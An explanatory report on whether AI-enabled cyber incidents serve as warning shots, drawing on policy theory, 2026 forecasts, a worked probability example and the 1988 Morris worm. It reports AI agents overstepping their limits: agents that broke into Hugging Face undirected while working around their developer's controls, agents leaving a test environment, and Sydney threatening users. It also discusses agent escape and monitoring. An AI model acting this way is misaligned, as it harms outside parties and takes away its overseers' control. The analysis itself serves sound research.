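# AI-enabled cyber incidents as early warning shots of advanced AI risk

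## What a warning shot is and how an incident can change policy

In debates about artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger. That danger is usually that AI systems will surpass human abilities and escape human control, or that people will use such systems to do harm on a scale they cannot reach today. Neither has happened, so people have to judge the odds from smaller events. Some advocates of strict AI rules have also hoped that a smaller event would move governments to act in time.

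Cyber incidents are obvious candidates for warning shots. AI models are good at writing and analyzing code, and attackers were already disrupting critical infrastructure (the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, fuel, hospitals and telecoms) before they had AI to help. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps, such as running commands, to reach a goal. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

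An AI-enabled cyber incident could lead to two kinds of response, which people often confuse. Defenders can harden computer systems by making them more difficult to break into or quicker to recover. Much of this work is routine, such as installing updates. But no update exists for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, which is one reason quick recovery counts as hardening. Governments can also limit AI development itself, for example by restricting the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A country could harden its systems very well without slowing frontier development at all. Whether an incident worked as a warning therefore depends on which response one had in mind.

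### Directed attacks and undirected breaches

An AI-enabled attack is one that people direct and AI helps carry out, such as when a criminal has an AI agent search a hospital's network for weak passwords. An undirected AI breach is an intrusion by an AI agent that no person told to attack that target. The agent breaks in while working on a task someone gave it. If an operator sends an agent against one company and the agent goes on to break into a second, the intrusion at the second company is undirected, however hostile the operator was. Calling a breach undirected does not imply malice or awareness in the model.

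AI-enabled attacks show what people with bad intentions can get a model to do, and how well the developer's safeguards hold up against them. An undirected breach, which no attacker ordered, is evidence about developers' control of their own models, because the developer's instructions, training and containment failed. Screening customers and closing abusive accounts might reduce misuse, but it does nothing about an agent that oversteps while working for its own developer. Hardening servers helps in both cases, which makes it easy to treat an undirected breach as an ordinary security failure and fix only the server.

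The definition of an AI incident affects which events people count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, includes situations in which AI systems caused or very nearly caused real-world harm. Another repository also includes events that could cause harm, while recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to harm. An intrusion that an engineer stops halfway could therefore appear in a public catalog without triggering a legal duty to report it.

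AI attribution is the public judgment that AI was a material cause of an incident, and it is separate from identifying the attacker. Investigators may trace an attack to a gang but never learn how much of the work a model did, or they may find clear traces of an AI agent but not know who was behind it.

### How events reach the agenda, and what happens then

The most widely used account of how disasters change policy comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health care and transportation policy for a 1984 book. Kingdon saw policymaking as three largely independent streams (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*), rather than as an orderly sequence in which officials notice a problem, commission solutions and pick the best one. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, researchers, civil servants and interest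 groups work on proposals, often for years, until they are technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people whose support they need. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the balance of parties and the willingness of those in power to act.

Major change needs all three at once, during a policy window, a limited time in which new rules can pass. In Kingdon's account, a window can open after a disaster, but also when a statistic worsens or a government changes. Attention shifts quickly and good proposals take years to develop, so a proposal generally has to exist before the event. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep one ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

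This predicts that rules passed after an incident should resemble proposals that existed before it. The response to the September 11 attacks fits the prediction. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks reported only in 2004, too late to inform that law or the founding of the Department of Homeland Security. After an AI-enabled cyber incident, policy would probably favor hardening over restraining frontier development, because security agencies and software companies have had decades to prepare proposals, while plans for restraint are much newer.

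A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols and officials' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland proposed a stricter definition in 1997, which is described in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor et al., 2021), a paper he co-wrote. Under this definition, a *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls on a definable place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

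Under this definition, an event need only reveal a possible future harm, so a cyber breach with modest damage can qualify. The community of interest need not live in one place, so it can include the customers of a hacked company. The requirement of simultaneous discovery is harder to meet. A company may find an intrusion months after it began and tell the authorities before the public, so the two do not become alarmed at the same time.

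Birkland's theory predicts attention better than it predicts laws. Sudden, severe and concentrated harm should draw more notice, which is why a plane crash gets more attention than the same number of deaths spread over many car accidents. Events close together reinforce one another. Kingdon found that every interviewee who mentioned aviation accidents did so in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and within a year or so of a midair collision over San Diego. The research that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience has to accumulate. Birkland concedes that nobody can know how "focal" an event was until its effects have played out. In earlier work, Birkland looked for those effects over the following two years.

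In the original theory, an event made the causes of a problem clearer and so narrowed the choice of remedies. Birkland has since given up much of that view. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and poor funding of school programs, and Congress passed the two kinds of measures within its reach, harsher penalties and funding for school security and violence prevention. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed no one by most accounts, and the industry presented it as a success for its redundant safety systems. American nuclear power was already in decline by 1974, though many people believe the accident ended its growth, so we should be cautious about crediting a single incident with a change in policy. Events can speed up a trend or break a deadlock, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did when it led to the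 Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but Birkland no longer thinks they create policies by themselves.

Neither theory is precise enough to forecast what a given AI incident will do. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, and they report complaints that researchers use the same terms with different meanings. Scholars also disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. *During Disaster* excludes it from the classic definition because it unfolded slowly and experts had expected something like it, while the abstract of *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* presents it as a prime example. The dispute matters for AI because incidents may accumulate steadily without a single shock. The theories are still useful because they direct attention to which proposals already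 existed, who was in power, and how suddenly the news broke.

### Eight criteria for a warning that works

In August 2026 a group of writers who favor an immediate halt to frontier AI development set out eight criteria for judging whether an AI incident would lead to effective action:

- The event has to be *likely*, in the sense that it is plausible given what people know now.
- It has to be *timely*, coming while an effective preventive response is still possible.
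- It has to be *visceral*. People must notice it and feel its effects, and the writers think much discussion of warning shots wrongly stops at this point.
- It has to be *sudden*, so that society experiences a shared moment. If the harm builds up slowly, people get used to each new level of it.
- It has to be *unexpected*. An event that observers had fully predicted gives them no reason to revise their beliefs.
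- People have to *attribute it to AI*. Public perception is what counts here, and AI need not actually have been responsible.
- It has to produce *backlash*, meaning hostility toward further AI development, as opposed to demand for AI-based defense.
- A *response* has to be *available*: a well-formed and legitimate policy, with well-placed advocates.

The list overlaps with the older theories. Suddenness comes from Birkland's definition, and the availability of a response roughly matches Kingdon's policy stream. The politics stream is nearly absent, since no criterion covers whether the people in office are willing to act. AI attribution and backlash are new, and they reflect the writers' aims. Backlash is necessary only if the goal is to restrain AI development. If an incident led to a large program of AI-assisted repair, someone whose goal is safer hospitals and power grids would call it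 a success, while the writers would call it a failure. They expect most backlash after a cyberattack to turn into demand for this kind of defense.

### Who is able to read an event as a warning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes the assumption behind all of this, that people can recognize a warning shot when it happens. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened that time, so one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that the company has already patched. On this view, promising to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is circular, because it means promising to be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing.

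Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behavior, people made memes about it, and interest soon faded. People can see a near miss as a disaster narrowly avoided or as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, and those with something to lose from caution have a reason to prefer the second reading. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had grown used to a series of earlier warning signs, a pattern known as normalization of deviance.

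This objection is strong against anyone who says they are waiting for a warning shot but cannot describe one. It is weaker against the study of past incidents. If a warning shot is whatever people take as evidence of a larger danger, then whether they took an incident that way is a factual question, and the answer can differ between security engineers, legislators and the public. Gwern's definition is also stricter than this report's, which includes events with real victims as long as they fall short of catastrophe.

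Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people will recognize an incident as a warning only if they already understand the danger. Suppose an AI in charge of intensive-care machines causes several thousand deaths. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One would report a power outage, another a bad software update, and some families would suspect murder. By the time an investigation found the true cause, much of the public would have moved on. Elmore has a stake in this argument, having founded PauseAI US, an advocacy group that works largely to build that prior understanding. But the argument agrees with Kingdon's view that major events hold attention only when they reinforce a problem already in the back of people's minds. A personal account of the Hugging Face breach, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, also fits. It describes someone who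 had read arguments about AI catastrophe for years and found them convincing, but did not feel they were real until the breach, though one account from a person so familiar with the arguments is weak evidence about everyone else.

The need for surprise is in some tension with the need for preparation. Perhaps an incident can satisfy both if its type is familiar but its timing or scale is surprising, though few incidents would qualify.

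People who learn from an incident may still learn about the wrong danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want frontier development stopped, make this point in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to overpower humanity would not make clumsy failed attempts first, so any survivable disaster will come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then respond that the solution is a smarter model or a defensive one. The argument relies on their view that a superintelligent AI would leave no second chance, which many researchers dispute. But even under milder assumptions, an incident can differ from the danger people fear. For example, a ransomware attack that a model helped write is weak evidence about whether future models will obey their developers.

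### Four questions for each case

These theories and objections suggest four questions to put to every incident, with or without AI.

The victim, security professionals, officials and the public may learn of an incident at different times and have different views of what it was about. When an incident involves AI, they may differ on whether they attribute it to AI at all.

*What was hardened?* The answer should name particular changes, such as flaws repaired, backups built or access withdrawn, along with who made them.

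When an incident leads to a new law, it matters whom the law binds. Requiring pipeline operators to report intrusions is different from requiring AI developers to contain their agents. A new law is also weak evidence that anyone learned from the incident. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programs.

*What lasted?* Birkland's two years are a reasonable minimum for judging this. The older cases are at least that old, but the July 2026 breach was less than five months old in early December.

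## Forecasts that the first widely recognized AI disaster will be a cyberattack

Throughout 2026, AI executives, former security officials and intelligence agencies warned that a major AI-enabled cyberattack was close. Most predicted an attack, or only better tools for attackers. Listeners could easily infer that the first AI disaster will be a cyberattack and that the public will see it as an AI disaster, but hardly any of the warnings included a prediction that an attack would come before a biological or financial disaster, or that people would recognize AI's role. If people blamed a large blackout on a foreign government and never thought about the AI model that helped the attackers, they would learn nothing about AI from it.

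### What the warnings of 2026 predicted

The phrase "world-shaking cyberattack", often linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came from an interviewer. In the April 2026 interview, Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, the news site's co-founder Mike Allen said he had heard from AI companies that such an attack could well come that year and "would get people's attention". Altman answered that this was "totally possible" and that avoiding it would take a tremendous amount of work. His own prediction was milder, that within a year there would be significant cyber threats "we have to mitigate", which could come true without any disaster. In an accompanying column, Axios (2026) reported that Altman considered cyberattacks and biological attacks the two most immediate threats, which does not rank one above the other. Axios also conceded that Altman has every reason to hype the technology.

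In February, Axios (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. The question presupposed an attack, so most of the answers concern its form. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most definite, calling an attack on a new scale "assured", maybe in one year, maybe in five. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, feared a blackout in which the attackers also disabled the backup systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, worried most about hospitals. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected attackers to hit a few targets or one industry, because it would make no sense to use up their best tools on everything at once.

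According to Axios' *The Big One*, the experts generally considered a deliberate strike on a chosen target no more probable than escalation by accident. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described a scenario in which attackers lose control of their AI agents, which then hit a poorly protected target such as a water or food supplier.

On June 22, the heads of the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning, published on the NSA's website as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." This is a forecast of what models will be able to do. The agencies added that breaches will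 occur, but they advised installing updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and rehearsing for incidents, and admitted that none of these actions was new. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the statement cited no classified sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies knew more than everyone else.

On August 27, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations published an open letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". This could happen through thousands of modest intrusions, without a sudden shock that would serve as a focusing event. The signatories asked for stronger cyber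 defenses, many of them using AI tools that some signatories sell, but did not ask for any measures that would slow frontier development. TechInformed, a technology news site, found no deadlines or binding commitments in the letter.

The boldest forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". That deadline falls in 2027, and such an attack would be easy to recognize.

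### Forecasts that someone has scored

The prediction closest to a recognized first disaster appeared in the 2025 edition of the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field. It was that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations, which would require governments to treat the attack as an AI matter. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, an essay on the prediction, required an urgent session convened because of a specific attack and excluded scheduled debates. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction "Partial". AI risks had reached the UN Security Council on September 23, but the graders could not establish that any attack had triggered an emergency debate, so the prediction appears to have failed by the essay's standard.

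A crowd of 67 forecasters did better on a narrower question. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a state's hackers, with substantial help from AI, would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 1, 2026. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough to count. One forecaster's page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, implies a consensus of 20% on January 12. The consensus had fallen to 15% about a month later and ended at 4%, and no such attack occurred. The question excluded criminals without ties to a state, so even a deadly AI-assisted ransomware attack on a hospital might not have counted.

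On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether, before 2025, a G20 country would suffer an infrastructure disaster that cost over $1 billion and was widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. The 84 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Forecasters gave 5% to dschwarz and will_aldred's companion question, which asked about a theft of intellectual property worth over $10 million, also "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. They gave a higher probability to a question that did not require attribution and asked only for a major cyberattack that used language models in some important way. With a deadline of September 30, 2024, that question drew 35% from 32 people, but no such attack happened. The Metaculus (2023) version, which ran to the end of the year, also resolved negatively, and its 132 forecasters finished below 1%.

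Forecasters who gave low numbers have so far done better on the scored questions. This is weak evidence about the next few years, because the questions covered short periods and the Metaculus deadlines passed before AI agents could do much hacking.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), written for the research center GovAI, Halstead and Righetti study worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), particularly those that destroy or lock up data. They count two such worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of around 13% a year. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for the chance of a worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026. They asked respondents to assume that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could use frontier AI to develop an "elite exploit"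 in three months of full-time work, and that the AI was free to download and had no safeguards. An elite exploit is attack code that takes over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything.

The median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%, which are 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without the AI advance (roughly 12% and 5%). Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the rounds ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the standard for AI hacking. Halstead and Righetti did not think the condition had been met yet, because nobody had publicly released a version of that model without strong safeguards. The experts had expected it to be met in 2031 and the superforecasters in 2029, but those dates now seem conservative to Halstead and Righetti.

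None of these numbers is the probability that the first widely recognized AI disaster will be a cyberattack. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about AI harm events and cybercrime losses as separate items, so the case for a cyberattack coming first has to rest on arguments.

### Reasons to expect cyber first

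Hacking consists largely of reading and writing code, which is what AI models do best. An agent can also try an attack, see at once whether it worked and try again, whereas someone designing a pathogen may wait weeks for a laboratory result.

Rapid progress in 2026 made the year's early assessments obsolete. TechInformed reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described fully autonomous attacks as still limited, because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without losing track of what they had done or failing to recover from simple errors. Halstead and Righetti write that frontier models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits during their survey, and that exploit writing then improved dramatically with Claude Mythos Preview. According to TechInformed, OpenAI concluded in its own report on the July breach of Hugging Face that capable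 agents can work around technical controls and get into outside systems without human direction. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an independent assessment.

One breach is not enough to estimate how often agents would succeed elsewhere, and a company with alert staff might catch them early. But the breach weakens the objection that models cannot complete a long operation without human help.

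Cyberattacks also need no laboratory. Someone who gets a model to design a pathogen still has to grow and release it, while an exploit is ready to use once the code works. Halstead and Righetti's respondents broadly agreed that elite exploits are much harder to develop than anything else a worm requires, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. An attacker who gets the exploit from AI therefore has few obstacles left.

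The number of possible attackers matters too. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security stopped most of this, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Some people were therefore willing to launch such attacks but lost the ability. Several survey respondents added that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they target their attacks poorly. The experts Axios interviewed similarly feared accidental escalation.

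Attackers also benefit from timing, because AI speeds up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing repairs more than it speeds up installing the repairs. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of popular software install 90% of updates within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect a powerful new model to raise the risk of worms at first. The risk may fall later, as developers use the same models to repair software before they sell it.

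How dangerous that period is depends on who has the model. CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes agencies expected the advanced hacking abilities of frontier models to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. If freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months, defenders would have about six months before a new capability reached everyone, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model. By Halstead and Righetti's figures, that would be enough time for most users of popular software, if defenders promptly used the closed models to find the flaws. It would be too short for a hospital or water utility whose equipment no longer receives updates. The delay also wouldn't protect against someone who gets past a closed model's safeguards, or against a developer's own agents.

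### Reasons for doubt

People have predicted a catastrophic cyberattack many times. In October 2012 Panetta, then the defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. No cyberattack on the United States since then has come close to that. In 2026 he told Axios that an AI-enabled attack could equal several nuclear bombs, which is at least as dramatic a warning. He may be right this time, but the earlier predictions did not come true, which is a reason to ask what has changed.

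Cyber operations in war have mostly had temporary and reversible effects, but *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will change this. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy systems were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Caracas briefly lost power during a recent US operation in Venezuela, but special forces still had to carry out most of the operation. One explanation, which the paper takes from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, is that attackers usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control. A faster attack, for instance, tends to be weaker or harder to control.

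Bahrami and colleagues think these limits come from the human operators, who can only find so many targets and write so many exploits. If AI agents attack faster than the victim can recover, outages that are individually reversible could add up to lasting damage. They propose measuring this as the speed of attack divided by the speed of recovery, which is a useful way to frame the disagreement because AI can raise both. The lead authors work at companies that build or sell AI security products, and their case is mostly an argument about where the trend leads. They also set a high threshold, an attack strong enough to change how a state behaves. A week without working hospitals in one region would be a disaster for the people living there but would fall far short of that threshold.

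Power grids look harder to bring down than many of the experts' warnings suggest. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack on the grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Van der Merwe also finds no single narrow technical bottleneck that AI could remove, whereas there seems to be one for worms. The argument that the first widely recognized AI disaster will be a cyberattack is therefore stronger for a worm that wipes office and hospital computers than for a national blackout.

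The security professionals whom Johnson interviewed or quoted in September for CyberScoop object to a different claim. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne complains that people use cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments", moving from AI that can hack everything to AI that controls everything and kills everyone. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's botnet forecast "not a credible warning". The forecast leaves out how the botnet would break in, persist or escape law enforcement. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of the best models copying themselves and escaping, because they need very expensive machines that essentially exist only in data centers.

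These are good objections to the idea of an AI taking over the internet, but they are weaker against a costly attack directed by people, which doesn't require the AI to copy itself. An agent can also damage outside systems while its model stays on the developer's own machines. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cyber agency CISA, makes the broader point that developers can monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behavior, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. If companies do this well, cyber disasters will be less frequent, but it is much less certain that they will do it than that they could.

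A harder problem for the forecast may be that people won't recognize a cyberattack as an AI disaster. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, told Axios to expect a "quiet evolution of familiar tactics" that blends into normal operations. Indus Khaitan, a security executive, went further in the same newsletter, predicting that the first major attack would be a slow theft of passwords and keys that nobody would recognize as a cyberattack. Bahrami and colleagues observe that a six-hour power outage is seen as "disruption" while a destroyed substation is seen as "damage", though both do real harm. An AI-enabled attack also has human culprits. If a Russian gang shut down a chain of hospitals, most of the anger would probably go to the gang and to Russia, and the model's part would be a technical detail that investigators confirmed months later, if at all.

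### Other candidates for the first disaster

A biological attack is the obvious alternative, and Altman listed it alongside a cyberattack. It would probably do more harm, but investigators might struggle to prove that a model had helped. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This estimate covers gaining capabilities as well as causing harm, so it cannot be compared with a forecast for cyberattacks alone.

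An ordinary AI malfunction may be the most likely alternative to a cyberattack as the first widely recognized AI disaster. In late 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. That implies a constant rate of about 0.26 a year, twice Halstead and Righetti's historical rate for billion-dollar worms. The comparison is rough, since worms are only one kind of cyberattack and an agent that broke into a company without being told to might also count as a malfunction. Still, a forecaster who took both numbers at face value would not expect a cyberattack to come first. People can also blame the maker of a faulty product, although the cause could emerge slowly, as in Elmore's scenario of failing intensive-care machines.

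The first widely recognized AI disaster could also happen in financial markets. The State of AI Report predicts that in 2027 a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to AI agents that placed similar orders for small investors. Such a move might not be a disaster, but the prediction does include official attribution to AI. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, described to Axios the military danger that leaders will trust what a machine tells them and become bolder than they should be. A war that began this way would be a disaster, but the governments involved would have reason to blame each other rather than AI.

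### A worked example with illustrative numbers

Suppose that disasters of each kind strike independently and at constant average rates. Let the yearly rates be 0.10 for AI-enabled or undirected cyber disasters, 0.02 for biological ones and 0.03 for all others. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any forecast. The chance that cyber comes first is its share of the total rate:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 67%

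Now suppose that the public recognizes only some disasters as caused by AI: half of the cyber disasters, 30% of the biological ones and 90% of the others. Multiplying each rate by its chance of recognition gives 0.05, 0.006 and 0.027 recognized disasters a year, or 0.083 in total. The chance that the first *recognized* disaster is a cyber disaster is then

0.05 / 0.083 ≈ 60%

The cyber recognition rate is probably the least certain of these inputs. With everything else fixed, the answer moves as follows:

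| Chance that the public recognizes a cyber disaster as AI-caused | Chance that the first recognized AI disaster is cyber |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 73% |

If the chance that a cyber disaster is widely recognized as an AI disaster is below about one in three, the first recognized disaster is no longer more likely than not to be a cyberattack. This is true even though cyber disasters still happen twice as often as all the others combined. Only the product of the rate and the recognition chance matters, so the forecast stays the same if attacks become twice as common but half as likely to be recognized.

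The recognition chance is an average over two kinds of event. Suppose people direct three-quarters of cyber disasters, and the public attributes 40% of those to AI. The remaining quarter are undirected breaches, with no human attacker to blame, and the public attributes 80% of those to AI. The recognition chance is then 50%. If undirected breaches made up a larger share, this average would rise, and the first widely recognized AI disaster would be more likely to be a cyber disaster, even if the total number of disasters did not change.

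Even if a cyberattack is the most likely first disaster, it may not happen soon. With a combined rate of 0.083 per year, the chance of any recognized AI disaster within five years is about 34%, and the chance that one occurs and the first is a cyberattack is about 20%. If a new generation of models doubled all three rates, disasters of every kind would tend to happen sooner, but the odds of which kind came first would stay the same. The arguments for a cyberattack coming first amount to predicting that its rate will rise before the others do, because an exploit doesn't require a laboratory and a downloadable model can spread the ability to write one within months.

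## The Morris worm of 1988

The case for expecting a cyberattack first is strongest for worms, and the first worm to spread across the internet did its damage by accident. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University, released a program he had designed to copy itself onto many computers without drawing attention. By the next morning it had disrupted most of the major research centers in the United States.

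The internet was then mainly a network for researchers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described it in *Computer Security* (1989) as more than 500 networks linking over 60,000 computers, with nobody in charge overall. Morris's program spread without human help, unlike earlier viruses, which had mostly infected personal computers and relied on people to spread them unwittingly, such as by sharing an infected diskette.

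### Why it got out of hand

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) lists four ways Morris found to break into computers. Sendmail, a program that delivers email, had a debugging feature that let a remote sender run programs on the machine, and some versions shipped with the feature switched on. Fingerd, a program for looking up other users, reserved a fixed amount of memory for incoming text. The worm sent more text than would fit, and the excess overwrote part of fingerd with the worm's own code. The worm also guessed passwords, trying users' names, a list of 432 words and the infected computer's own dictionary. Many local networks also let users move between "trusted" machines without a password, so the worm could spread from one infected machine to the others.

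Morris did not want several copies of the worm on one computer, because they would slow it down and expose the worm. Each arriving copy therefore checked for an existing copy and normally stopped if it found one. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by making a clean machine report that it was already infected. To get around this, Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that report. He expected few repeat visits, and thought routine shutdowns, typically every week or two, would clear any extra copies.

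Morris badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machines. For example, if copies reached an infected machine seven times a week, it would gain about one extra copy, which would disappear at the next shutdown. But if each copy reached seven infected machines an hour, it would add about one more copy each hour. The total would then double hourly, and a machine that started with one copy would have about 64 after six hours.

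When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late to help. A chronology among the papers with the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) lists a warning, presumably the same message, that was posted from Harvard at 3:34 a.m. and took 26 hours to reach MIT.

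Morris intended the break-ins but not the damage. According to the court, he wanted to show how poor network security was, which would make the worm a kind of deliberate warning. But he released it from MIT to hide where it came from and made it difficult to detect and kill, which doesn't fit well with that aim. If the worm had worked as planned, it might have warned nobody. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had created the internet's first network, wrote that small infections were harder to notice and that the worm's author could easily have made it less visible. The damage came from a mistake in Morris's instructions, which the worm followed exactly, unlike the AI agents that left their test environment in 2026.

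### The estimate of 6,000 machines

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. Most accounts put the number at about 6,000, which GAO traced to press reports. These reportedly relied on an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole network of 60,000 computers. But the worm could infect only two makes of computer running versions of Unix based on Berkeley's, and there is no reason to think that every site had as many of these as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

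The cost is even less certain. The same researcher estimated total losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, because two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, put their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000. A trade magazine article, Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, gave a figure of $96 million. Almost all of the cost was staff time and lost computing time, since the worm destroyed no files, and it varied widely between sites. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent about 500 hours on the problem, although the worm had attacked only one or two of its machines, while the research institute SRI spent about three hours. Multiplying a guess at the number of machines by an average cost is therefore a poor way to estimate the total.

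### Who noticed, and what they thought it meant

System administrators noticed the worm within hours because their computers slowed to a crawl. The military's network monitors mistook it for routine activity and learned of it only when the University of Pittsburgh notified them early on Thursday, November 3. University experts did most of the work of stopping it. Programmers at Berkeley posted a repair for sendmail that morning and one for fingerd late that night, and most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening.

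Officials treated the episode as a near miss. The Defense Department's review team thought the department had escaped a major catastrophe because of "a few talented people" and the nature of this particular worm. Computer experts told GAO that, with slight changes, the worm could have erased files, or gone undetected for weeks while it altered them. The people responsible for computer security therefore took the incident as a warning about a more destructive worm. The lesson was accurate but narrow, and it directed attention more to the next emergency than to the software that had let this one happen.

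### A response team within five weeks

On November 8, more than 75 researchers and administrators met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, to review the attack. Many of their complaints were about communication. Users had not known whom to call. Sites that had disconnected from the network to protect themselves had more trouble receiving the repairs. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting repairs and struggled to tell which ones worked.

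The group recommended a central coordination center, a response team and a bank of telephone lines that could broadcast instructions if the network failed. It also wanted the government to stay on good terms with the "old boy network" of computer scientists who had beaten the worm.

William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, had a similar idea and proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" in a memo to the agency's head. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute agreed on November 14 to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on December 6, 34 days after Morris released the worm.

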